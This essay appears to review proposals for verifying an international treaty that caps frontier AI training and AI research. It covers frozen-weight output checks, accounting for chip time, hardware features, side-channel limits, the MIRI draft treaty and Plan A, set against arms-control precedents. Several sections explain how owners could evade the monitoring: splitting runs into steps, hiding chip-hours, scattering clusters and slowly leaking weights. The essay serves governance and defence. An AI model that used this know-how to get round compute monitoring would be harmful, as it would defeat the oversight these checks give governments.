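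A model might have 600 billion parameters and use 30 billion of them for each token. At two bytes per parameter, its weights fill 1.2 terabytes. The owner freezes the weights and the code that runs them, and gives the inspectors a hash of both. From then on, every output must be reproducible from that frozen copy plus a small amount of new data and computing.

A million tokens of conversation is about 2 megabytes of text. Processing each token takes about 2 operations per parameter in use, so a model using 30 billion parameters needs about 2 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^6 = 6 × 10^16 FLOP for the whole text, which one H100 can do in two minutes. Inspectors could limit a single job to these amounts of text and computation.

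Training the same model up to MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 5.6 trillion tokens, or 11 terabytes of text. Treated as one job, the run would exceed the data limit by a factor of more than 5 million and the computing limit by a factor of 17 million.

The owner could instead cut the run into millions of small steps. But each step would have to start from the weights the previous step produced, which the frozen copy doesn't contain. The owner would have to supply those weights as new data, and they take up 1.2 terabytes, which is 600,000 times the limit. If the owner trained anyway, it would have outputs that no permitted job could reproduce, or chips that had been busy with no outputs to account for the time.

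The paper argues that no data centre could pass such a test while doing a frontier training run, even with a training method designed to beat it. This argument is theoretical, and hostile teams still need to attack a working system. But the limits are so far apart that a modest improvement in training methods wouldn't close the gap.

Frozen weights also help prevent reinforcement learning, which depends on updated versions of the model that inspectors would refuse to load. But an owner could still send the model's legal answers to a hidden site, which could train another model on them. The test only limits what monitored chips can do, so finding hidden chips requires a separate search.

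### Accounting for chip time and permitted training

Inspectors also have to check for work that leaves no trace in the outputs. Scher and Thiergart propose that each data centre keep a record of what its chips did and show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

A site with 10,000 H100s, each doing 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, can do about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a month. An owner could reach MIRI's limit by hiding 8% of that month's work, or 0.6% of a year's work. To detect this with a power meter, engineers would have to predict the electricity use of each declared job very precisely, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

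One way to close the gap is to wipe the chips' memory. Inspectors fill the memory of a group of chips with random data, then ask for pieces of it back within a short deadline, which leaves no room to store a half-trained model. Cankaya estimates that wiping a group's fast memory would take tens of minutes, but wiping its solid-state drives would take hours.

A cap would still allow some training, so inspectors must also be able to confirm that a declared run was as small as the developer claims. The developer can save intermediate results as it trains and hand over their hashes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system of this kind, AFTUNE, for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model. AFTUNE divides the model's layers into blocks and records what passes between them. The customer later picks one block and a range of training steps, and a secure processor repeats only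 that part. Treaty inspectors could use the same method, but Baker and colleagues warn that researchers don't yet have reliable tests for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about it, so nobody would have to hand over any data. Many experts consider such proofs far too slow for the largest models, but Peigné (2026) disagrees in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Cankaya would switch to them if they mature but doesn't want to wait for that.

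### Functions built into chips

Some recent AI chips have a feature called confidential computing. A sealed part of the chip runs a program that the chip's owner can't see into or alter, and signs a statement identifying the program. A developer could load its model and an inspector could load a secret test, and each would see only the score. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks this makes some verification possible today but doubts that it would withstand every attack by a government.

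According to *Beyond Training*, large cloud companies sell the hardware for this but don't use it in their main AI services. The paper estimates that if a law required them to use it, they could comply within two to three years.

A stronger design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor next to the AI chip in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor can take snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described FlexHEG as being at an early design stage. The estimate may still have been right about how long the engineering would take, since that work can't start until it is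 funded.

Any built-in function requires both governments to trust the same chip, which Cankaya considers close to impossible. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemistry of its transistors, a change that is almost undetectable even with an electron microscope. He adds that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

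### Keeping the owner's secrets

Cankaya would get round this problem by having each side trust only its own computers. The sealed room on the owner's site would hold at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. All the sets would receive the same data and do the same work, and nothing would leave the room unless their answers agreed. The parts that both sides must trust are simple, such as the splitters, which are strands of glass that anyone can examine under a microscope.

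Some information may still leak, for example through faint radio signals. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that governments can tolerate a slow leak. At 5,000 bits a second, stealing a model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years, and stealing the 1.2-terabyte model in the paper's worked example would take about 60 years.

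Trade secrets can be much shorter than weights. At the same speed, a thousand-word description of a new training method would leak in about ten seconds. Cankaya accepts that even a few bits could matter in the sealed room, so he would guard that room far more strictly than the rest of the site. He thinks the room might need only three racks of equipment, which would make the stricter security practical.

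*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, favours a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and verified, where they could run such checks in private. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* says builders can already make very secure sites with proven technology. These sites would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted access, which wouldn't suit an ordinary AI business but which inspectors could work with.

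### Cost and time to readiness

| Assessment | Ready now | Needs more time |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Physical inspections; whistleblowers and interviews have strong precedents | Most technical methods, which need years of research |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Whistleblowers, interviews and spying, with little preparation | Chip features, taps and sensors, which cheats could probably evade until research advances |
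| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Agreements to pool resources | Rules on what data centres compute, after up to five years of serious effort |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Some checks on the amount, use and rough location of compute | Advanced functions on chips, which need a few years |

These assessments agree that work can start now and that the technology will take several years. They disagree more about what the technology can achieve. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts' estimates of what it would take to build checks into hardware so that governments could verify each other ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Harack and colleagues are more confident, even though they assume that developers can train AI across scattered sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty must cover secret military uses of AI.

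People disagree partly because they have different equipment in mind. Pessimism is reasonable if verification needs a chip that both Washington and Beijing trust. Taps, splitters and separate computers avoid that requirement. Cankaya wants a system made mostly from parts already on sale that technicians could install in weeks or months.

He expects owners and governments to accept the monitoring system only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 10,000 H100s at $34,000 each, those limits are $34 million and $3.4 million. For a world stock of 20 million chips at the same price, they are $68 billion and $6.8 billion. These are targets, and nobody has yet built the whole system and measured its cost. The tens of millions of dollars that optimists estimate would probably pay for developing the equipment but not for installing it everywhere.

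Trials in 2026 have been small. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used four chips and say that a company's engineers could install similar software with a couple of weeks' work. They report that the engineering firm Amodo Design has built prototypes of a traffic limiter and a network tap, and that another group, Ulyssean, prototyped a tap in 2025. Amodo has also run a first test of memory wiping. Nobody seems to have published a trial at a working frontier data centre, which would run a mixture of training, inference, experiments and non-AI work that these prototypes leave out.

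### Weaknesses that research can and can't fix

Research could make tampering harder, and hostile testing would show which devices fail. Research could also help inspectors classify unusual work, such as weather simulation on AI chips or the small experiments that Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test. Checking compliance with limits on AI research itself is a separate and harder task.

Scher and Thiergart warn that several scattered clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to cover fairly small data centres. Research could make monitoring equipment cheaper, which would let governments monitor more sites, but how small a data centre to inspect is a political choice.

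Military sites are mainly a political problem. Hashes and sealed rooms could in principle show that an army's computers aren't training a frontier model without revealing what they are doing. But a government would still have to let a rival's equipment into the building, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even a site's location or computing capacity can reveal strategic information. Exempting military sites would leave a legal place to train the models the treaty forbids.

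Verification is hardest for mobile devices. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" extent today, and to a "limited" extent after five years of serious effort, because armies won't let rivals examine the software in their drones. This is a serious obstacle to a weapons treaty but a minor one to delaying AGI, since developers train frontier models in data centres.

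## Restricting research on algorithms

Better algorithms get more out of the same computing, so new models could become more capable each year even if inspectors found every large data centre and confirmed that nobody was breaking the cap on training. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some research as well as large training runs, although they call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

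### Why a cap on compute may not hold

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, ordinary home computers will eventually be able to train dangerous models. Steady progress would give governments some warning that the compute cap was failing, but a single invention might not. The transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

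A research ban could make the cap last much longer. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative.

Suppose a dangerous model requires 100 times the compute that MIRI's cap allows. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the cap will block that model for 4.2 years. If a ban on algorithms research cuts effort to a tenth and progress slows in proportion, the cap will block it for 42 years. But progress may slow less than that. If it varies with the square root of effort, the delay will be about 13 years. In either case, one lucky discovery could end the delay sooner.

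### What MIRI's draft would ban

The draft treaty restricts research on:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or dramatically reduce the compute it takes
- ways to spread training over scattered sites or otherwise evade the compute limits
- better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them

The draft leaves research on particular applications unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

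A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited work. Governments would have to outlaw prohibited research and stop people from funding, teaching or publishing it. Each country would need an agency to punish violations and receive reports from people who make a forbidden discovery by accident. Developers doing medium-sized training runs could use only methods on an approved list.

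The boundary between permitted and restricted research would be hard to draw. A hospital researcher who learns to train a scan-reading model on a tenth of the usual data has done permitted medical research, but the same method might work for general models. Safety researchers would run into this problem often, since a better way of making a model follow instructions can also make it more useful. If the boundary were too strict, it would hold up the safety research that the delay is meant to make time for.

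### How governments would check

Scher leaves the exact boundary open and asks how governments could tell whether people were respecting it. He lists 28 methods. Five of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, would make cheating less likely without checking anything.

| Target | Main methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | A small team leaves few traces |
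| Known AI organisations | Automated code review, resident auditors, monitored work computers, registration of research plans | Staff can do forbidden work elsewhere |
| Declared chips | Checks on training code, training data and what people ask models to do | Undeclared chips escape the checks |
| Existing models and methods | Better security, limits on models that can do AI research | Nobody can yet prove what a model is unable to do |

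Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best at finding secret projects. The SEC has paid financial informants more than $2 billion since 2010, and Scher would also offer asylum to informants' families. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, with the researcher's own government supervising. Scher would also consider using lie detectors. Scientists haven't shown that they work reliably, but a suspicious result could still prompt an investigation.

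He prefers automated checks at known organisations. An AI system would read all the code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations to inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would need to be sure that the system had received everything and that nobody had tricked it. Human auditors could also work on site, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

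A cheat might develop a new method on a few hidden chips and then use it for a large training run in a declared data centre. Inspectors could catch this by comparing the run's code with known methods. They would miss it if the cheat did the large run in a hidden data centre too, and Scher considers large hidden data centres the most difficult problem.

Small hidden clusters are a problem too. Scher cites Barnett's finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP, for around half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s can do that much computing in three days, and MIRI's hardware limit would let anyone own sixteen without monitoring. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so someone cheating with eight chips could produce plenty of ideas but would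 struggle to find out which ones work at scale.

### How many people can push the frontier?

Scher thinks the number of people who matter is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in reports on six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and got 2,708, which they raised to about 5,000 to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. David Luan, then head of an AGI laboratory at Amazon, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget. More broadly, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

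These differences determine whether interviews are practical. If an interviewer can conduct 250 interviews a year, 160 interviewers could question 20,000 researchers twice a year. Questioning a million people that often would take 8,000 interviewers, and most of the interviews would be a waste of time.

Governments could also pay researchers to stop working on AI algorithms. In 1994 the US and other countries set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Paying 5,000 leading AI researchers $1 million a year each to work on something else would cost $5 billion a year, about the price of 150,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

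The premise gets weaker as AI systems take over more of the research. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. With their help, less skilled people could do work that once took an expert, so governments would have more people to watch. A secret project could also manage with a smaller staff, so it would be less likely that someone reports it. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the project in a given year, cutting the staff from 500 to 50 lowers the yearly chance of a report from 39% to 5%.

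Once AI can do all the research, anyone breaking the rules will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, inspectors would have to check what people use models for on every sizeable cluster. Scher suggests preventing such models from being built, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data and capping scores on tests of research ability. This is much easier before the models exist. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously seem good enough to advance AI research substantially by themselves. Governments can't rely on that judgement now, so a plan based on watching a few thousand experts should start early.

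### Publishing everything instead

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project also wants to slow the improvement of algorithms, but in the open. Axios reports that the group would force AI companies to be more transparent and would spread power across more companies and countries.

Under the proposal's preferred version, the public could see nearly all the code, experiments and training runs at frontier developers. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres to run experiments. Model weights and some of the training data would stay inside the data centres. To make the weights harder to steal, the data centres would send out no more than about a megabyte a second, and everything they sent would also go into a public archive. A 1.2-terabyte model could still leak in two weeks at that rate, so guards would also have to check the content of what was sent.

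The case for publishing is that regulators can't write good rules for work they don't understand, and the people who understand it best now work for the companies being regulated. If everything were public, academics and competitors could point out dangerous practices and catch violations that a few overworked auditors would miss. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms if their rivals could copy each one immediately. And a company or government would find it much harder to train a secret loyalty into a model.

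Publication would help covert projects, though. The AI Futures Project's very rough guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, compared with 14% if researchers lived and worked in sealed sites. If legal research tripled training efficiency every year, five years of leaks would make a covert project's training about 40 times as efficient under full transparency, but only about twice as efficient with sealed sites. A transparent system would have to slow progress by about four-fifths to leak as little as the sealed sites. One critic of the plan thinks regulators could slow it by much less than that.

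Publication would also give away part of the American lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. In this model, a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than you would expect from the size of its lead, because the follower has less and less to copy as it catches up. Publishing everything would let the follower copy faster.

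The AI Futures Project accepts these drawbacks because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. MIRI's draft bans the publication of prohibited research because MIRI thinks one successful covert project could kill everyone. Publication makes more sense if legal research will continue. If governments can stop the research, there will be little new to publish, and keeping existing methods secret will matter more.

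### Atomic secrets, encryption and recombinant DNA

In 1940, before governments required secrecy, Leo Szilard and other physicists started withholding papers that might help Germany build a bomb. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes one unpublished measurement, which showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead, and never obtained enough.

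The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made such secrecy law. It covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Information on these subjects is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it, unless officials release it. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 so that companies could build civilian reactors, but the system is still in force. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so secrecy didn't stop determined governments. It may have helped keep the weapons from terrorists, but so did the difficulty of getting uranium and plutonium, whereas an AI researcher with a stolen idea can try it on chips that are already on sale.

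Through the Cold War and until 1996, the US also treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. The government moved commercial encryption to more lenient rules that year and dropped most of the remaining limits in 2000. By then businesses needed encryption for online trade, and foreign programmers were writing their own. This is a discouraging precedent for restricting AI algorithms, which are also easy to copy and worth a lot of money.

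In July 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The halt lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists replaced it with guidelines that still ruled out the riskiest experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The US National Institutes of Health issued its own rules in 1976 and relaxed them in later years as the work came to look safer. Asilomar shows that scientists will stop for a few months when they share a worry and expect to resume. MIRI is asking AI researchers, whose employers would lose billions, to accept a halt that might last decades.

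### Free speech and free inquiry

American courts might strike down a research ban. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers training algorithms, because people write, discuss and teach them, but not model weights, which only instruct a machine. A law that classified AI research as secret would be a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it is published. Courts presume that such a ban is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

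Human extinction would be irreparable, but it is harder to prove that the harm would be immediate, since a paper on more efficient training harms nobody until someone uses it to build a model. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't settle the question either. In 1979 the government invoked it to try to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

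Congress would have a stronger legal case for requiring licences for training runs and model releases, which Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow. It could also require licences for large experiments without restricting papers. This would not cover theoretical work or small experiments, but it would avoid the hardest constitutional dispute, which MIRI's proposed ban on teaching and publishing would raise immediately.

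Either way, Congress would have to pass a new law, because no agency now has the authority to classify AI research. Under normal procedures, budget-office reviews and public comments on each major rule would then take up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft it. Algorithms improving threefold a year would become about twice as efficient in that time. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt the agency from these procedures, although they also let the public object to a bad rule.

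Scher warns that governments could use his methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. To reduce this risk, he proposes relying on informants and automated checks where possible, and having people look at private material only when a check flags a problem. These safeguards would help in a country with independent courts, but much less where the government already watches its scientists.

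Scher and colleagues reply to the free-inquiry objection by arguing that restricting a few thousand specialists now would spare governments from monitoring everybody's computers later, which would be worse. This argument is strong for anyone who accepts that the world needs a long-lasting cap on training. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far away, or not especially dangerous, has good reason to reject both the restrictions and the monitoring.

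## Drafting a treaty and its institutions

A country can ban training runs and research only within its own borders. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China paused together and nobody stopped other countries, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A longer delay requires a treaty that covers every country able to build a frontier model.

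### Two full designs

MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, has fifteen articles. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the US and China would form an Executive Council that governs by unanimous agreement. The council would oversee a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, monitor training and update the technical rules. MIRI attaches notes on older treaties with similar clauses, so diplomats could use the draft as a starting text.

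Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story and has no treaty text. Its six authors assume that the US makes good choices, and they try to portray other countries' behaviour realistically. In 2029 the US and China agree to avoid a race. They declare their chips and stop all new training while they negotiate, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*. Training then resumes in data centres that both sides can audit, under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, according to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, they stop again when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment. Development restarts in 2040.

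| Choice | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| First members | US and China | US and China |
| Main prohibition | Training above a compute cap, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Training above a shared capability ceiling |
| Inspectors | An international body, working alongside American and Chinese inspectors | Each side's auditors in the other's data centres; national regulators supervise companies |
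| Disputes | The Executive Council, unanimously | Bargaining between governments |
| Changes to the limits | The technical body, subject to a veto by either country | The US and China together |
| Benefits for other countries | Security, and chips for permitted uses | Data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates |

The two groups disagree mainly about how long a deal can last. The AI Futures Project thinks that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade, so it wants to use the time to build AI that can help with safety research. It acknowledges that anyone who expects a deal to be stable, and doubts that more capable AI would help much with safety, has good reason to prefer a halt.

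### Which states must join first

Both designs begin with the US and China because most of the world's compute is there. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow once these two agree. They would also give council seats to states with special leverage over AI development.

Taiwan is the most obvious candidate to join the treaty, because TSMC makes advanced chips there. But China regards Taiwan as part of its own territory and would refuse to sign a treaty that Taiwan also signed. Taiwan isn't a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons, but the agency inspects Taiwan's reactors under an arrangement that also involves the US. A similar arrangement could allow inspectors into TSMC's factories without Taiwan signing the treaty.

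A treaty open to everyone also needs a rule for when it takes effect. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. A two-thirds rule would work badly for compute because the US, with 72% of the world's total, could meet that share alone. China has about 10%, so the threshold would have to be above 90% to ensure that the treaty couldn't take effect without China. At that level, a few smaller countries could together block it too.

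Drafters could instead name the countries that must ratify before the treaty takes effect, but each country named could then hold it up. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 named 44 and has never taken effect. MIRI's proposal would avoid this problem by starting with two countries and adding the rest later.

A treaty would be difficult for the United States to ratify. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent, that Congress controls the money, and that private companies own the laboratories and data centres. Consent takes two-thirds of the senators voting, so if the Democrats have 56 seats and all 100 senators vote, a treaty would need at least 11 Republican votes. An agreement approved by simple majorities in both houses would be easier, and President Nixon used that route in 1972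 for his interim agreement with the Soviet Union on missiles. Congress would still have to pass laws giving inspectors access to private buildings.

Friedman also doubts that China is suited to independent auditing, even if its government is good at building infrastructure and directing companies. This is a bigger problem for Plan A, which depends on open research, than for MIRI's draft, which depends more on counting and watching chips.

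### What the treaty forbids

Article I of MIRI's draft would forbid members from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in their territory work towards it. MIRI modelled it on the first article of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would also have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban against outsiders, though they would not have to enforce it against outsiders themselves.

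Inspectors can't check a country for superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, so the later articles ban things they can measure, mainly training runs above 10^24 FLOP and unmonitored groups of chips. The US and the Soviet Union used a similar numerical limit in 1974, when they agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Unlike the explosive force of a kiloton, the capability of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP increases each year.

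A numerical limit can also shift competition to whatever it doesn't cover. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of each navy's battleships. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies competed in building cruisers until a 1930 treaty restricted those too. A cap on training could similarly shift spending to inference. MIRI's draft limits this shift by restricting research and chip production and letting the technical body test new models and update the thresholds.

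Plan A's ceiling applies to capability, so developers can't get around it with better algorithms or more inference. But the two governments must agree on what a system can do, which developers may not know until they have built it. Plan A would also forbid AI systems from advancing AI research at explosive speed, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It recommends against publishing frontier models' weights, because covert projects could use them and anyone could remove their safeguards.

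The plan lets companies keep building data centres. One of the authors, Thomas Larsen, accepts that this makes sense only if covert projects are a serious concern, verification is reliable, and governments can reliably destroy the chips if the deal fails. A participant in a discussion with the AI Futures Project prefers a variant that heavily restricts the chip supply but lets work on algorithms continue. The participant guesses that this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would leave less hardware for governments to fight over if the deal collapsed, but better algorithms would help any covert project.

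### Who inspects, and how often

Under MIRI's draft, the technical body's staff would read a developer's code and data at the developer's site, so that no copies left the building. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve each medium-sized training run.

Either country could use this rule to hold up the other's permitted work. A Chinese hospital network might wait months for an American inspector who had no real safety concern. Drafters could reduce the problem by requiring written reasons within a fixed time, though somebody would still have to judge whether the reasons were valid.

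Under Plan A, each country's regulators supervise its own companies, with no such joint approval. The other country's auditors check that the monitoring equipment in the data centres works and that nobody has tampered with it. Auditors in the chip factories check that new chips go to monitored sites. Alexander thinks the equipment could be ready in one or two years, sooner than most specialists who have studied it expect.

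The rest of the oversight would come from Plan A's rule that frontier research be public. An employee of METR, a group that tests AI models, doubts that governments will adopt this rule, because publishing the research would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets. According to *total research transparency would be nice*, a narrower system based on outside auditors is more likely.

#### Detection-time goals

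The IAEA sets its inspectors two kinds of target. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material needed to make one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. A "timeliness goal" is how soon inspectors should notice that such an amount is missing. The goal is one month for separated plutonium, which a country could turn into a weapon within weeks, and one year for low-enriched uranium, which would need much more processing.

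Treaty drafters could set similar targets for compute. If inspectors check a site every T seconds and each H100 does 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the number of chips that could complete a forbidden run between two checks is

N = limit / (5 × 10^14 × T)

| Time between checks | H100s needed for 10^24 FLOP | H100s needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 23,000 | 2.3 million |
| 1 week | 3,300 | 330,000 |
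| 30 days | 770 | 77,000 |
| 1 year | 63 | 6,300 |

To enforce MIRI's cap, inspectors would have to detect the misuse of as few as 770 H100s if they checked monthly, but could miss up to 3,300 if they checked weekly. If efficiency triples in a year, a third as many chips could train an equally capable model, so these thresholds would have to fall. The IAEA has never had to lower its "significant quantities", the approximate amounts of nuclear material that could be enough for a bomb, for such a reason.

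A monthly count of chips would not reveal a forbidden run, because the chips would still be in their racks with the same serial numbers, whereas plutonium taken for a bomb would be missing at the next inspection. Inspectors therefore need a continuous record of what the chips did, which is why MIRI draws more on the IAEA's round-the-clock cameras and sensors than on its periodic visits.

#### Inspections under START

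Under the START treaties, the US and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, exchanged data and inspected each other's sites to check it. New START, in force from 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could check a few missile bases against the declared figures, and satellites monitored the rest. START I also required both sides to share the signals their missiles sent back during test flights. MIRI draws partly on START I for its rules on consolidating chips and sharing information.

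Missiles are much easier to count than AI chips. New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, while the world has tens of millions of AI chips. The eighteen inspections a year that New START allowed might be enough to check a few giant data centres, but not every site with more than 16 H100s.

Chip factories would be harder to monitor than missile factories. From 1988, American inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and could examine anything large enough to hold a banned missile. An AI chip fits in a coat pocket, so inspectors at TSMC would have to count wafers and working chips inside the factory, where the manufacturing processes are valuable secrets.

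#### Inspections on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. In the convention's first 28 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, partly because governments feared retaliation and embarrassment.

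MIRI took its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but required the Executive Council to approve them. Because the council decides unanimously, the US or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Drafters could fix this by also copying the convention's voting rule, under which the accused country has no vote and an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. It would be hard to get the US and China to accept that rule, but without it, challenge inspections would restrain only the other members.

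An AI treaty would also have to let inspectors in sooner than the chemical convention does. Under that convention, a state can keep inspectors out of a site for up to 108 hours after they arrive. Nerve agents leave traces that are hard to clean up in that time, but a data centre's staff could stop a training run and delete the evidence within minutes. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could also finish a run at MIRI's cap in 2.3 days, before the inspectors got in. Inspectors would need access within hours, and records that the staff couldn't alter.

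#### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries from developing or keeping biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system until the US rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose American secrets without catching cheats.

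A treaty that consisted only of promises not to build superintelligence could fail in the same way. Compute is easier to check than biology because a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips, while a dangerous germ can grow in an ordinary laboratory. MIRI's proposed ban on certain research is much closer to the biological convention, because a few people with a few chips can break it. The American argument about secrets and cheats would apply again.

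### Who settles disputes

MIRI's draft would give a member five days to answer a question about its compliance. If the dispute continued, the Executive Council could arbitrate. After confirming a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the member give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger action against the project.

The council would work reasonably well as a judge of countries other than the US and China. It could do nothing in a dispute between those two unless the accused country agreed.

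Plan A has even less procedure, as a critic of the AI Futures Project complains in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. The critic quotes an episode set in 2031, when a Chinese company gets promising early results with AI that keeps learning after its release. The method would be worth a lot of money, but safety checks depend on studying a model before release. Chinese regulators allow the method, while American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and eventually both countries ban it.

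Plan A's general rule is that everyone bans whatever most nations agree is unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The critic replies that nations sign agreements to avoid settling every question by a contest of strength. Avoiding such contests matters more under Plan A than under most treaties because each side could destroy the other's most valuable investments.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a plan called mutually assured compute destruction, under which China would build its new data centres in Canada and the US would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal ended, the US could seize the Chinese chips, so China would destroy them first, and the US would likewise destroy its chips before China could seize them. The chips would also eventually have software that let either country halt them at any time.

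The critic thinks a leader in Beijing or Washington would worry that the other side might use this power in an unrelated dispute. Radar can detect a missile launch, but there is no comparable signal that AI has become dangerous, so a government would have to rely on experts who disagree.

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but still thought a loose arrangement was better than none. There is some support for this view in the history of arms control. The START treaties had no judge, but each set up a joint commission where American and Russian officials discussed complaints in private and settled or dropped many of them. The World Trade Organization, the critic's example of a proper procedure, has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because the US blocked the appointment of new judges.

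Still, a commission that can talk for months would be too slow to deal with a training run that takes weeks. Drafters could add a rule that work stops as soon as either government objects, and resumes after, say, 30 days unless a technical panel upholds the objection. One model for the panel is the tribunal that the US and Iran set up in 1981. Each country chose three judges, and those six chose three more from other countries. The tribunal has decided thousands of claims between two hostile governments, though most were about money and many took years.

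### How members change the terms

Under MIRI's proposed treaty, a technical body could update definitions and methods unless a council member vetoed the change. More fundamental amendments would need the council's unanimous approval, and members would hold a review conference every three years. Under Plan A, the US and China raise the ceiling by mutual agreement.

Both designs therefore give each of the two countries a veto. If the two governments can't agree under Plan A, the ceiling stays where it is and AI gets no more capable. Under MIRI's draft, disagreement leaves the compute cap unchanged, but developers can train more capable models beneath it every year, so a government that secretly wanted a weaker cap would only have to block every update.

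Drafters could remove this weakness by making the cap fall automatically unless both countries agreed to keep it unchanged. If the cap fell to a third of its value each year, to match a threefold annual gain in efficiency, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would be 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 3.7 × 10^22 after three. By the fourth year it would be close to the level at which MIRI proposes to start monitoring, so members would have to lower that level too.

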